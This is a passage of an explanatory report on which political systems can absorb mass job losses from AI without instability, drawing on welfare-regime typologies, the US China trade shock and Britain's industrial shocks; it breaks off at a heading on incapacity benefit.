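# Which political systems can absorb mass job losses from AI without instability

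## What it means for a political system to absorb job losses

Jobs disappear all the time, and most people who lose one find another. But sometimes a country or region loses so many jobs within a few years that it becomes a political matter. This can happen when cheap imports undercut a group of industries, a government stops supporting its state firms, a coalfield closes, or machines take over the work. *Job displacement* means losing a job because the work is no longer needed there, whatever the cause. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in this because it could displace people in many occupations at once.

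Suppose two countries each have ten million workers and each lose a million jobs in three years. In the first, most of the displaced households can still pay their rent. The governing party does badly at the next election, its rivals take office, and politics goes on under the same rules. In the second, the same number of households live off savings and relatives, strikes turn into riots, and a few years later a government that took power legally suspends the constitution. Since the losses were the same size, the difference must come from the countries themselves, such as what the state pays and to whom, whether its offices can deliver the money, and whom the people who lost their jobs hold responsible.

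A political system *absorbs* job losses when both the incomes of the displaced households and the constitutional order survive them. A police state that keeps order among people who have lost everything has survived the losses without absorbing them, and a government that pays out large sums can still fall. The definition does not require democracy, so a one-party state that keeps its laid-off workers out of poverty and its own rules in force has absorbed the losses as fully as a parliamentary state that does the same. Incomes can survive in part, and the usual measure is the *replacement rate*, the share of former earnings that benefits replace after job loss. The household is a better unit than the worker, though, because a second wage or a parent's pension often supports a family after one member loses a job.

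### Levels of instability and sizes of shock

Instability covers events of very different severity. The mildest is *party upheaval*, in which voters leave the governing parties for radical ones but the rules of politics hold. *Unrest* means mass protest, riots or political violence. The most severe is *regime breakdown*, in which another constitutional order replaces the old one. A system can absorb job losses and still go through party upheaval. One could even count the upheaval as part of how a democracy absorbs the losses, since voters who can remove a government have less reason to fight it. Unrest is a warning sign, and regime breakdown means by definition that the system has failed to absorb the losses.

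An *employment shock* is the displacement of an unusually large share of the workers in a country or region within a few years. A *small* shock displaces under 3 per cent of the workforce (fewer than 300,000 people in a country of ten million workers), a *large* one around 10 per cent (about a million), and a *mass* shock a quarter or more (at least 2.5 million). Real cases also fall between these sizes. A loss that is small for a nation may be a mass shock for the towns where the jobs were concentrated.

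### What the state pays, and to whom

*Compensation* is public money or services for people who lose from an economic change. Unemployment benefit is the simplest form. Governments also use *active labour market policy*, meaning public spending on retraining, job placement and subsidised jobs. Under *short-time work*, the state pays part of the wage for hours not worked so that workers keep their jobs. *Early exit* moves displaced workers out of the labour force through early retirement or disability pensions.

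Which of these a country uses depends a good deal on its *welfare regime*, the typical way it divides responsibility for people's income between market, state and family. *The Three Political Economies of the Welfare State* (1990), by the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen, is the source of the standard classification. He sorted the rich democracies into three clusters by how far people can live decently without selling their labour, which he called decommodification. He objected to ranking countries by how much they spend. British social spending grew under Margaret Thatcher, he pointed out, almost entirely because so many people were out of work, while a country with low spending on some programmes may be better at keeping everyone employed.

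The United States is his leading example of a *liberal* regime. Benefits there are modest, often means-tested, and subject to strict rules. When he wrote, unemployment benefits lasted at most six months in the United States, compared with thirty in Denmark. The American middle class relies on private insurance and employer benefits, so people who lose their jobs can lose much of their protection at the same time.

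In a *conservative* regime such as Germany's, the state runs compulsory insurance and ties benefits to past employment and status, so a long-serving steelworker fares much better than a young person with a patchy work record. The system also relies on families as a backup. Once a German had used up the normal entitlement, further help depended on whether relatives could afford to pay.

Sweden belongs to the social democratic cluster, where benefits are universal and generous enough that the middle class relies on them too. Esping-Andersen stressed that this regime both promises full employment and depends on it, because a country can pay for such benefits only if most people work. Mass job losses shrink the tax base just as more people claim benefits.

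He also thought class explained why hostility to welfare spending in the 1980s was generally weakest where spending was highest. Middle-class voters defend programmes they use, he argued, while liberal welfare states depend on the support of a smaller, poorer group. If he was right, displaced workers in Sweden or Germany have more allies among people who still have jobs than displaced workers in the United States do.

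No country fits one type perfectly. Esping-Andersen listed Denmark as close to the liberal cluster and, a page later, as a candidate for the social democratic one. Critics have complained more about the countries he left out. He classified only Japan among the East Asian economies, and Kühner recounts in *Analyzing the productive dimensions of welfare* an early criticism that he had put Japan in the wrong group.

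The political scientist Ian Holliday, in *Productivist Welfare Capitalism* (2000), proposed a fourth type of welfare capitalism for Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, in which governments subordinate social policy to economic growth. Social rights are limited and go mainly to people in productive work, and families provide much of the remaining support. At the time, Hong Kong had no unemployment benefit. Singapore's Central Provident Fund, a compulsory savings scheme, let people withdraw only what they and their employers had paid in, with interest. In such a system, a job is the main form of social protection, so the government has strong reasons to prevent job losses but few ways to deal with them afterwards.

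The post-communist countries had a different starting point, since the communist state had promised everyone work and provided much of its welfare through enterprises. It is doubtful that they now form a single type. Fenger (2007), in *Welfare regimes in Central and Eastern Europe*, compared government programmes and social conditions statistically and found these countries clearly distinct from the Western ones, but split into three groups: Russia with other former Soviet states, a more successful group including Poland and the Czech Republic, and a poorer one including Romania, Moldova and Georgia. A later comparison of how states treat young people, *Locating Central and Eastern European emerging welfare regimes*, puts Estonia near the Nordic countries and Latvia, Lithuania, Croatia and Slovenia near the German model, with no post-communist cluster left. "Post-communist" therefore best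 describes where these countries stood in the 1990s, when their major employment shocks came.

*The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) defines a *rentier state* as one whose economy relies on substantial income from abroad that few people work to produce and that goes chiefly to the government. In the Arab oil states of the time, 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force produced and distributed the oil wealth that made up 60 to 80 per cent of national output. Governments spent this money on their citizens, levied virtually no taxes, and hired nearly every citizen who wanted a government job. Beblawi argued that people who pay no taxes ask for less say in politics.

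That habit of public hiring lasted. According to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, over 90 per cent of working nationals in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates were on the public payroll in 2010, while foreigners did almost all the private-sector work. Job losses in private firms would therefore fall mostly on people who have no vote and few claims on the state. But the system is vulnerable if the state cannot keep hiring its citizens. *When rentier patronage breaks down* (Hertog, 2025) describes young Gulf citizens who have no government jobs left to take and must compete with low-paid migrants. Hertog treats them as a new social class, and thinks its emergence helps explain unrest in the region since the late 2000s.

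Specialists have added still more types. According to Emmenegger, Kvist and colleagues (2015) in *Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism*, Esping-Andersen answered that a typology is meant to simplify, so each additional type is worth less than the one before. Six types are enough for this report.

### State capacity

A welfare regime is a set of promises, and *state capacity* is the ability to keep them by raising taxes, running programmes that reach people, and keeping order. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), the political scientists Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman similarly distinguish extractive capacity (getting revenue), coercive capacity (controlling the territory) and administrative capacity (competent officials, good records, offices throughout the country). They find that the three tend to go together, and combine them into a single yearly score for most of the world's states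 from 1960 to 2015.

Capacity differs from generosity because a state may be able to do something and choose not to. Hanson and Sigman argue that measuring a state by what happens in its society confuses a decision not to use power with a lack of it. They cite Francis Fukuyama's description of the United States, where government does relatively little but enforces what it does very effectively. If the American government wanted to replace most of the income of a million displaced workers, it could find them and pay them. A weak state may have a generous unemployment benefit law but no reliable list of who had a job, too little tax revenue, and local offices that pay months late or keep the money.

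Capacity is also different from authoritarian strength. Hanson and Sigman exclude rulers' freedom to act without consulting anyone from their definition because they treat it as part of regime type. Oil states are unusual because they can spend lavishly without much of the apparatus that taxation requires, especially the knowledge of each household's earnings that a targeted benefit needs.

### Four accounts of how job loss becomes instability

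The best-known account is the *compensation thesis*, which grew out of research on trade and the size of government. In the 1970s, the political scientist David Cameron set out to explain why public revenue took a growing share of national income in some rich countries. Cameron (2006), in *The Expansion of the Public Economy*, recalled that left-wing government seemed to be the answer except in the Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland, where revenue had risen steeply although the left had seldom governed. All three were small and traded heavily, and his 1978 article gave openness to trade a central place in the explanation. Later work supplied reasons. *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (Rodrik 1998) found the link between trade and the size of government across rich and poor countries alike, and explained it by the role of public spending as insurance against risk. Openness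 on its own was no longer associated with bigger government once Rodrik allowed for how far it came with volatile export prices or reliance on a few products.

Peter Katzenstein applied the argument to politics in his study of seven small European states. These countries let world markets reshape their industries and compensated the losers, through standing negotiation between government, employers and unions. *The corporatist model and its value* (2010) quotes his conclusion that economic flexibility and political stability are "mutually contingent". John Ruggie saw a similar bargain across the post-war order, which he called *embedded liberalism*. Governments opened their economies and in return took responsibility for cushioning the effects at home. The prediction is that, for a shock of a given size, politics will stay calmer the more a government compensates, and that voters under greater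 threat will demand more compensation.

The second half of that prediction has a theoretical difficulty, which Barth, Finseraas and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Rise of China Lead to the Fall of European Welfare States?*, set out in a small model. A voter in a given region has the interest

*v* = *u*(*w*(1 − *bg*)) + *h* · *u*(*g*)

where *w* is earnings, *g* the generosity of benefits, *b* the cost to the voter of each unit of generosity, *h* the voter's risk of needing the benefits, and *u* the satisfaction that income brings. The first term is life in work after tax, the second life on benefits. An employment shock raises *h*, and with it the wish for generous benefits. But it also lowers *w*, and under the model's assumption about how strongly people dislike risk, a tax of the same percentage hurts a poorer voter more. The two effects pull in opposite directions. In regions of eleven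 European countries that faced Chinese imports, Barth and colleagues found the income effect the stronger, so that hard-hit places moved away from parties that favour the welfare state.

An older account comes from the Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that economies had normally been "embedded", or contained within social obligations, until nineteenth-century governments tried to let markets regulate themselves and treated labour as a commodity like any other. He called the result the *double movement*, in which the market expands and society protects itself through a countermovement to restrain it. *International regimes, transactions, and change* (Ruggie, 1982) lists the interwar events that Polanyi interpreted this way, including the New Deal in the United States, Sweden's unorthodox budgets, Soviet five-year plans, Fascist corporatism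 in Italy and the Nazi economic order. Each put the economy under closer political control, though they had almost nothing else in common.

Polanyi's prediction is therefore less reassuring than the compensation thesis. A severe shock will almost certainly provoke some protective reaction, but that reaction could take different political forms. If democratic governments fail to shield people, movements that promise to do so by other means will gain support. People may also refuse to settle for money and try to stop the change itself, through tariffs or bans or by keeping new machines out. *The Next Great Transformation*, an Ideas Letter essay that applies Polanyi to AI, argues that disruption is nearly certain but its form is unpredictable.

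In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson assume that an elite shares its income when it fears revolt. In their simplest model, the poor gain from revolting when the elite's share of national income is larger than the share a revolution would destroy. The elite can respond with concessions, with repression, or by giving up power. Protesters can win a promise of benefits this year, but the poor know that nothing holds the elite to it once the protesters go home. The elite may therefore give up power by extending the vote, which makes the promise believable.

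In this theory, hard times raise the danger of upheaval, because people lose less by it when there is less income to disrupt. It predicts that displaced workers get compensation when they can organise and threaten those in power, and when those in power would lose more by repressing them than by compensating them. Workers who are scattered or quiet get little, however great their need. A democracy can also break down without any revolt by the unemployed, because a rich elite may back a coup if the government redistributes a great deal from them.

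All three accounts treat income, or protection from the market, as the main thing at stake. On a fourth view, *blame and lost status* matter more. A job gives a person standing as well as a wage, so a foreman who loses his job loses standing even if he receives a full pension. The Ideas Letter makes this point about office work, where AI may remove the junior jobs from which people are promoted, even if total employment holds up. Whom people blame then determines where they direct their resentment. Barth and colleagues note that studies of trade shocks more often find voters punishing whoever is in government than turning to parties that promise more welfare. They present their own explanation of welfare cuts under globalisation as complementary to those that stress nationalism and social identity.

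If this view is right, early retirement on a good pension will keep households solvent but leave them angry, while a worse-paid job may calm people more than a benefit that pays the same. How people explain the loss will matter too. A factory that closes because a minister signed a treaty, or because a foreign owner moved it abroad, should cause more trouble than one that closes because nobody buys its product any more, even if the same number of people lose their jobs and draw the same benefits.

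## The United States after 2000: import competition from China

The share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6 per cent in 1991 to 8.4 per cent in 2007. Over the same period, China opened its centrally planned economy to trade and became the world's leading exporter of manufactured goods. Its share of American spending on goods rose from 0.6 to 4.6 per cent, and American industries such as textiles and furniture struggled to compete. The United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

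Economists call this import competition the China shock. Most of what they know about its effects in America comes from David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and their co-authors. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) estimate in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* that it eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. Two million is about 1 per cent of the country's working-age adults, so the shock was small nationally but large in places that depended on making furniture or clothes.

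Few economists had expected import competition from China to matter much. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) illustrate the older view with Hickory, a furniture centre in North Carolina. In that view, when its factories closed, the workers would find other jobs or move away. Before long they would be little worse off than people with similar skills in Houston or Miami, because the whole country would share the loss. Research on the China shock is largely about why this did not happen.

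### How the shift-share design works

American factories were closing for several reasons at once, including automation, so a count of closures cannot show how many jobs Chinese imports eliminated. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) instead divides the mainland United States into 722 *commuting zones*, clusters of counties within which people travel to work, and compares job losses in the zones that made the same goods as China with losses in the others. This is a *shift-share design*, in which the "shift" is the national growth of Chinese imports in each industry and the "share" is the fraction of that industry's workforce that a zone had at the start of the period.

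Take two invented towns, Alder and Birch. Each has 10,000 workers, of whom 3,000 work in factories. Alder makes furniture and Birch makes cement.

1. Start with the national figures. Suppose that 300,000 Americans make furniture, and that yearly imports of Chinese furniture rise by $3 billion over a decade. Another 100,000 make cement, and cement imports from China rise by $100 million.
2. Assign the new imports to towns by their share of each industry's workers. Alder has 1 per cent of the furniture workers, so it gets 1 per cent of the new furniture imports, or $30 million. Birch has 3 per cent of the cement workers and gets $3 million.
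3. Divide by the number of workers in the town. Alder's exposure is $3,000 per worker and Birch's is $300.
4. Do the same for every place in the country, and test whether factory employment fell further where exposure was higher.

In symbols, the exposure of place *i* is the sum, over all industries *j*, of

(*L*ᵢⱼ / *L*ⱼ) × (Δ*M*ⱼ / *L*ᵢ)

where *L*ᵢⱼ is the number of people in place *i* who work in industry *j*, *L*ⱼ the industry's national workforce, *L*ᵢ all workers in the place, and Δ*M*ⱼ the growth in Chinese imports of that industry's goods.

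Alder and Birch have the same number of factory workers and differ only in what they make. A general decline in manufacturing would hurt both towns equally, so comparing them isolates the effect of their different products. Autor and colleagues likewise controlled for how much manufacturing each zone had at the start.

When Americans are building a lot of houses, they buy more furniture from everyone. Imports from China rise, but Alder's factories are busy too, so the imports look harmless. To separate such rises in American demand from changes in China, the economists needed an *instrument*, something that affects Chinese imports but has no other connection with American jobs. They used China's exports to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. An American housing boom does not make the Danes or the Japanese buy Chinese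 furniture. If Chinese furniture sells better there too, the most likely reason is something in China, such as more productive factories or lower trade barriers.

They therefore calculated each zone's exposure a second time, using the other countries' imports in place of America's and local employment figures from ten years earlier, before firms could have anticipated the competition. They used this second figure to predict each zone's actual exposure, and related only the predicted part to jobs. With this method, each extra $1,000 of exposure per worker lowered the share of working-age adults in manufacturing by an estimated 0.60 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points without it. In the example, Alder's extra $2,700 of exposure would reduce its share by about 1.6 points, or some 240 factory jobs if it has 15,000 working-age adults.

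The instrument can fail when the same shock hits all rich countries at once. If they all had a housing boom, the method would still understate the damage. If new machines were making labour-intensive industries unviable in all of them, Chinese imports would be partly a result of those industries' decline rather than its cause. Autor and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but they point to China's faster growth in manufacturing productivity, which was 8 per cent a year against 3.9 per cent in the United States. They also checked whether the exposed zones were already losing factory jobs faster than others in the 1970s and 1980s, and found that over the two decades together they were not.

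### Lost jobs that nothing replaced

By this method, Chinese competition explains 21 per cent of the fall in American manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007, or about 1.5 million jobs, and 26 per cent of the fall from 2000 to 2007. These estimates are deliberately cautious. Only about half of the growth in Chinese imports came from changes in China, so the economists counted only that half. Counting all of it would explain 44 per cent.

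The 2013 study could not detect any significant movement of people out of the affected areas, and other local employers did not take on the laid-off workers. For every $1,000 of import exposure per worker, the share of working-age adults with a job fell by 0.77 percentage points. A quarter of that fall was higher unemployment, and three-quarters was people who had stopped looking for work. Employment fell almost three times as much among adults without any college education as among other adults. Wages fell outside manufacturing but not within it, probably because laid-off factory workers competed for jobs in shops and on building sites while local people had less to spend.

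Those data ended in 2007, when Chinese imports were still growing. The surge levelled off around 2010, so Autor and colleagues could later follow the same places for nearly a decade afterwards. From 2000 to 2019, import competition lowered the ratio of manufacturing jobs to population by 1.54 percentage points, which is 55 per cent of the total decline over the period. For every hundred factory jobs lost to this competition, about 86 fewer people were in work, and the effects were still present in 2019.

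Places with few college graduates or a narrow range of industries did worst. The economists also looked at American coal regions, where employment rates stayed low for more than 25 years after the industry began to shrink in 1980. They conclude that the China shock was unusual in its size but not in kind, which makes it a more useful guide to other concentrated job losses.

### Places recovered, displaced workers did not

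Local employment totals eventually recovered. Earlier work had not separated what happened to the places from what happened to the people who had worked there. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) does so using government records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019.

By 2013, places exposed to Chinese imports had gained enough jobs outside manufacturing to offset the number lost, and after that their employment grew faster than elsewhere. But the new jobs went to different people, some of them immigrants in their first American job and others young adults who had been children when the factories closed. Many of these young adults were US-born Hispanics. Women took more than three-quarters of the net gain. The jobs were in shops, restaurants, schools and clinics, and about two-thirds of the growth was in the lowest-paid third of the national earnings scale.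 Because the population grew faster than employment, the share of people with a job stayed below its old level.

Most of the original factory workers stayed in their region. They became less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere, and white men account for all of that change. Most kept working in manufacturing until they retired, but their earnings grew more slowly. Some stopped working, and only a small share found jobs outside manufacturing. Those who had earned the least in 2000 were hit hardest, while the best-paid third had nearly caught up by 2019.

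This does not fit well with the 2021 article, whose population figures suggested that some immigrants had left, on net. The newer data come from records of individual workers and are better suited to the question. They also show that local job totals are an incomplete measure of recovery. A government that watched only those totals would have thought the problem solved by the mid-2010s, when most of the people who had lost out were no better off.

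### Is the effect as large as it seems?

Critics think the estimates are too high. *You Autor Know*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, cites several later studies that found problems in the original work. It argues that correcting them tends to cut the effect by more than half. It repeats Rothwell's (2017) complaint that the 2013 article pooled the 1990s, before the surge, with the years after 2000. It also objects that the economists later adopted a new measure of exposure, which gave effects almost three times as large, without saying much about why.

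The 2013 article also gives the basic estimate for each period separately, and the two are close, at 0.89 points per $1,000 in the 1990s and 0.72 after 2000. Pooling the periods is therefore a smaller problem than the change of measure, which is a good reason to treat the 55 per cent figure as the upper part of a range.

Another objection is that trade also creates jobs. American firms export to China, and they buy Chinese parts that make them more competitive. Autor and colleagues tested both. Counting exports reduced the effect on manufacturing by about a quarter, and leaving out imported parts reduced it by 18 per cent, so neither eliminated it. A deeper difficulty is that comparing places can establish that one lost more jobs than another, but not how many jobs the country lost altogether, since people elsewhere may have gained from the same trade. Some clearly did. In their 2025 essay,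 Autor and colleagues cite research finding that 40 per cent of the jobs that trade shifted from manufacturing to other work moved within the same companies. But the factory jobs disappeared mostly in low-wage parts of the South, while the new jobs in design and management appeared mostly in well-paid, well-educated cities, and few of the people who lost factory jobs got the new ones.

Consumers also gained, because Chinese goods were cheap. In most models, the United States as a whole gained slightly. But 6.3 per cent of Americans ended up with lower real incomes even after allowing for cheaper goods, according to *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on the Chinese economy.

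Local job losses matter more for political stability than the national total, and the evidence for them is much stronger. The critics may well be right about the national total, but even if the true effect on jobs is half the published estimate, the displaced workers still did not get the new jobs.

### What the government paid

The United States has a programme for exactly this situation. *Trade Adjustment Assistance* is the main federal scheme that gives financial support to workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. It played almost no part. In 2007 it paid out about $2 per resident of the country. Autor and colleagues estimated how much more each programme spent per resident, per year, for every $1,000 of import exposure per worker:

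| Programme | Extra spending per resident |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits (mainly Medicare and Medicaid) | $18.27 |
| Social Security retirement pensions | $10.00 |
| Social Security disability benefits | $8.40 |
| Income assistance for the poor, including food aid | $7.20 |
| Education and training aid | $3.71 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| All transfers, including others not listed | $57.73 |

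Some of these estimates are rough, and the true figure for medical benefits could be much higher or lower. The estimate for disability benefits is precise, and it is more than thirty times the estimate for Trade Adjustment Assistance.

About one in ten people who lost work after an import shock ended up on disability insurance. Applicants must establish that a disability prevents them from holding a job. Those who qualify also get public health insurance, and most keep the benefit until they retire or die, whereas trade assistance is temporary. The program thus gave the United States a form of early exit from the workforce, though no one had designed it as a response to trade. European governments have often openly chosen early retirement for displaced workers, while in the United States it came about through thousands of individual medical claims. Displaced workers who were healthy and 45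 got little from the program.

These transfers replaced only a small part of what people lost. The same $1,000 of exposure lowered household wages by $549 a year per working-age adult, while transfers rose by $58 per resident, or $113 per worker. The transfers therefore replaced between a tenth and a fifth of the loss, depending on which figure is used, and a good part of them went to doctors and hospitals rather than to households. Because the comparison covers whole communities, it gives a rough idea of the scale but not a replacement rate for any one worker. In the 2021 article, Autor and colleagues found that transfers remained higher in the exposed places up to 2019, mostly through Social Security and Medicare, but offset very little of the lost income.

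According to research that Autor and colleagues review, import competition also reduced local tax revenue and public services, which left local governments less able to help. The competition led to more children growing up poor and with a single parent, and to more drug overdose deaths among working-age adults, mainly men.

The United States could have paid more to workers who lost their jobs. It already ran a pension and disability system that reached people in every county, and the shock was small relative to the national budget. Low compensation was a political choice, consistent with the country's liberal welfare regime.

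### How voters responded

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) measures the political effects by applying the same design to television viewing, campaign donations and elections. It matches commuting zones to electoral districts and compares places at the 75th percentile of exposure (more exposed than three-quarters of the country) with places at the 25th. All differences below are between these two levels of exposure.

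By 2012 the conservative channel Fox News had gained 5.2 percentage points more of the cable news audience in places more exposed to Chinese import competition than in less exposed places. Total viewing of cable news did not change, so people were switching channels. Four-fifths of the long-run effect had appeared by 2008.

Between 2002 and 2010, contributions from left-wing donors grew by about 35 per cent more in the exposed districts than elsewhere, and contributions from right-wing donors by about 23 per cent more. The data do not establish that moderate donors gave more in the exposed districts. Turnout in congressional elections also rose by 2.6 percentage points more there.

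From 2010 the exposed districts were about 12 percentage points more likely than the others to elect a Republican to the House of Representatives. Many members linked to the Tea Party, a movement on the right of the Republican party, entered the House that year. Nearly all the gains went to the more conservative half of the party, and most came at the expense of moderate Democrats. The Republican share of the vote did not rise overall, however. Republicans probably gained enough votes to win close contests, while Democrats gained votes in seats they already held.

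The Republican presidential candidate's share of the vote rose by about one percentage point more in exposed counties than in less exposed ones, both between 2000 and 2008 and between 2000 and 2016. The effect was small, but the 2016 election was very close. In a related calculation, the same economists found that if the shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and with them the presidency. They present this as an illustration, and it assumes that trade affected the result only through these local shifts in votes.

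The move to the right came mainly from white voters. Exposure to Chinese imports helped conservative Republicans in majority-white counties and liberal Democrats in counties where most residents were Hispanic or not white. In the latter counties, liberal Democrats' chance of winning a seat rose by more than 21 percentage points between 2002 and 2016, while moderate Democrats' chance fell by almost as much. Republicans gained overall because far more districts are majority-white.

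Many of these estimates barely pass the usual tests of statistical significance, and splitting the data by race makes a chance result more likely. The study calls its evidence "strong though not definitive". Che and colleagues (2016) found that exposure to Chinese imports helped Democrats in both House and presidential elections. Their House result agrees with the 2020 study, which also found no Republican gain in overall vote share. The two disagree on presidential elections, though Che and colleagues covered an earlier period, 1992 to 2008. Still, the pattern across so many separate measures is hard to dismiss, and research on import competition in several European countries has also found gains for nationalist parties.

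This was an unusual form of party upheaval, as defined here. Only two parties had a realistic chance of winning, so American voters changed the kind of politician who won inside them rather than leaving for a new radical party.

The minority counties fit the compensation thesis, since liberal Democrats favour more social spending, but the white counties do not. Barth and colleagues found in Europe that poorer voters may want lower taxes more than better benefits. That could explain the white counties, but not why the minority counties went the opposite way after the same kind of loss. Group identity explains this difference better. Autor and colleagues discuss models in which an economic loss makes people identify more strongly with an ethnic or national group and vote for whoever seems to defend it. Competition for shrinking local budgets could divide groups in a similar way, and the study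 cannot fully separate the two explanations.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson suggest that the slow change they found in the exposed places made this worse, as older white factory workers stayed while younger newcomers, often Hispanic or immigrant, took the new jobs. That is plausible for the later years, but it cannot be the full explanation, because most of the newcomers arrived after 2010, when the move to Fox News had largely happened.

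### Protection instead of compensation

Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), whose results Autor and colleagues report, found that members of Congress became more likely to support protectionist trade bills when their districts faced more Chinese competition. The effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as large in competitive ones, where members had most to fear from angry voters. Their votes on other subjects did not change systematically. Up to 2008, sitting members in exposed districts were no more likely to lose their seats.

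This is close to what Polanyi would have expected. People who had lost a lot and received little compensation tried to stop the trade itself. Trade was also easier to blame than machinery, because people could point to a foreign country and a series of government decisions.

The Republican party had endorsed free trade since the 1950s. By 2016, 53 per cent of Republican-leaning voters told the Pew Research Center that free-trade agreements were bad for the country, compared with 34 per cent of Democratic-leaning voters. Candidates from both parties blamed China in that year's presidential campaign. Donald Trump won the election, and in 2018 and 2019 his administration put tariffs on most imports from China. The Biden administration largely kept them.

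The tariffs came at least eight years after the surge in Chinese exports had levelled off. By then many of the displaced workers had retired or left the labour force, and younger people in the same towns were doing other kinds of work. Autor and colleagues conclude in their review of the research that import tariffs appear to do little for regions with high joblessness. They see a better case for investing in struggling places under the right conditions, but note that hardly anyone has yet tested whether this helps places hurt by trade.

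## Britain: two industrial shocks a century apart

Americans who lost factory jobs to Chinese imports got little compensation, and many of their representatives turned to protectionism. Britain went through a similar import shock before the First World War, as German industry caught up. The areas exposed to German competition moved towards a party that offered free trade and social spending. From the late 1970s, Britain lost most of its mines and much of its factory work. Governments supported many of the displaced workers for decades, then cut the payments, and the areas that relied most on those payments voted heavily to leave the European Union.

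### German imports and the first welfare state

British imports from Germany almost doubled between 1880 and 1910, while Britain kept to free trade. *The German Trade Shock and the Rise of the Neo-Welfare State* (Scheve and Serlin, 2022) applies the shift-share design from the American research to the parliamentary constituencies of England and Wales, using 94 industries and each constituency's mix of jobs in the 1881 census. According to the article's online appendix, yearly imports of sheet iron and steel grew by about £51 per British worker in that industry between 1885 and 1910, and imports of lace by £18. A constituency where one worker in fifty made sheet iron or steel therefore had about £1 of exposure per worker from that industry alone.

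Scheve and Serlin tracked how each constituency changed over time, rather than using an instrument as Autor and colleagues had. They allowed industrial areas to follow a different path from rural ones. The result holds only if, without German competition, places that made lace or steel would have developed like other industrial places.

The census did not record unemployment as governments measure it now, so the measure here is the share of people it listed as vagrants or unemployed, with no occupation. Each extra £1 of imports per worker raised that share by about 15 per cent of its previous level. Imports also pushed slightly more people into unskilled work, as one would expect if skilled workers who lost their jobs took casual labour.

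Over 1885–1910 as a whole, exposure made no difference to the Conservative vote, but after 1900 each extra £1 of exposure reduced it by about 2 percentage points. In that decade, 15 per cent of contests were decided by a smaller margin than that. By then the Liberals had publicly backed social reform. They won the 1906 election and introduced old-age pensions (1908), labour exchanges to help people find work (1909), and health and unemployment insurance (1911).

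Scheve and Serlin think the imports affected the vote in two ways. People who saw neighbours lose steady jobs wanted insurance against losing their own, as Rodrik's account of trade and public spending would predict. The imports also changed ideas about who deserved help. Victorians commonly blamed poverty on bad character, but that was hard to believe of a skilled lace-maker whose employer had lost customers to a German firm.

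To test this, they counted references to "unemployment" and similar terms in 480 local newspapers and subtracted references to paupers and vagrants. Where German imports grew, newspapers shifted towards the neutral terms. Liberal candidates in exposed constituencies also gave more space in their election leaflets to social reform, labour exchanges and the Poor Law, the harsh local system of relief that the party promised to change. Campaigning in 1910, the Liberal chancellor David Lloyd George said unemployed people were "not responsible for the fluctuations in trade".

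The evidence on beliefs is the weaker part of the study. Newspapers may reflect what editors thought rather than what voters thought, although Scheve and Serlin argue that the imports should have changed both in the same way. The vote may also have been about food prices. Free trade kept food cheap, so families who had lost wages had good reason to vote against a party that was considering tariffs. The leaflets suggest that welfare mattered too, but they aren't enough to separate the two motives. Exposed constituencies may also have leaned Conservative before 1900 and would have swung back anyway, but the effect was still 1.8 points when Scheve and Serlin compared only constituencies with similar voting records up to 1900.

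Imports alone do not explain the welfare state either. *Why Not Equal Protection* compares Britain with the United States and argues that industrialisation, liberal values and workers' demands cannot explain why Britain adopted social insurance decades earlier. It looks for the answer in politics and the state. Scheve and Serlin do not dispute that the welfare state had causes other than imports.

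Conservatives also offered protection. Some of their leaders wanted tariffs, and in 1905 a Conservative government passed the Aliens Act, which mainly kept out Jewish immigrants from Eastern Europe. Conservative candidates in exposed places mentioned immigrants more often. Polanyi's countermovement therefore took several forms at once in Britain, and compensation won. Scheve and Serlin suggest some reasons, which they have not tested. The state did so little for the poor that new programmes promised a large improvement, and no welfare state had yet disappointed voters. The foreign-born share of the population was also only about a tenth of today's.

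### How the government defeated the miners

British factories employed nearly seven million people in the late 1970s and about five million by the mid-1980s. The loss was roughly 7 per cent of all jobs in the country, not far short of a large shock. *The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) puts employment in the coal industry at 237,000 in 1980, about 1 per cent of the workforce. But mining villages were often far from any city, and many had no other large employer, so for them the closures were a mass shock.

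In March 1984 the National Coal Board, which ran the state-owned mines, announced that it would close about twenty pits and cut 20,000 jobs. The National Union of Mineworkers, led by Arthur Scargill, went on strike for a year. A miners' strike had helped bring down a Conservative government in 1974, and Margaret Thatcher had backed away from another confrontation in 1981. Her government then prepared for the next one by stockpiling coal at power stations and arranging for some stations to burn more oil.

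During the strike, police from all over the country kept roads and pits open for miners who wanted to work, and made more than 11,000 arrests. The government reduced benefits for strikers' families by an assumed amount of strike pay, which the union was not paying. Courts seized the union's funds after it defied their rulings. The union was also weaker because Scargill refused to hold a national ballot and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. There were no power cuts that winter, and the miners went back to work in March 1985 without an agreement.

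The strike was unrest in the sense used here, and some of it was violent, but the men who fought the police still had jobs and were trying to keep them. After the defeat the pits closed one after another with much less trouble. The government offered lump sums to miners who left voluntarily, which made it hard for the union to organise resistance, and the Conservatives won the 1987 general election. Britain's last substantial deep mine closed in 2015.

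### From unemployment to incapacity benefit

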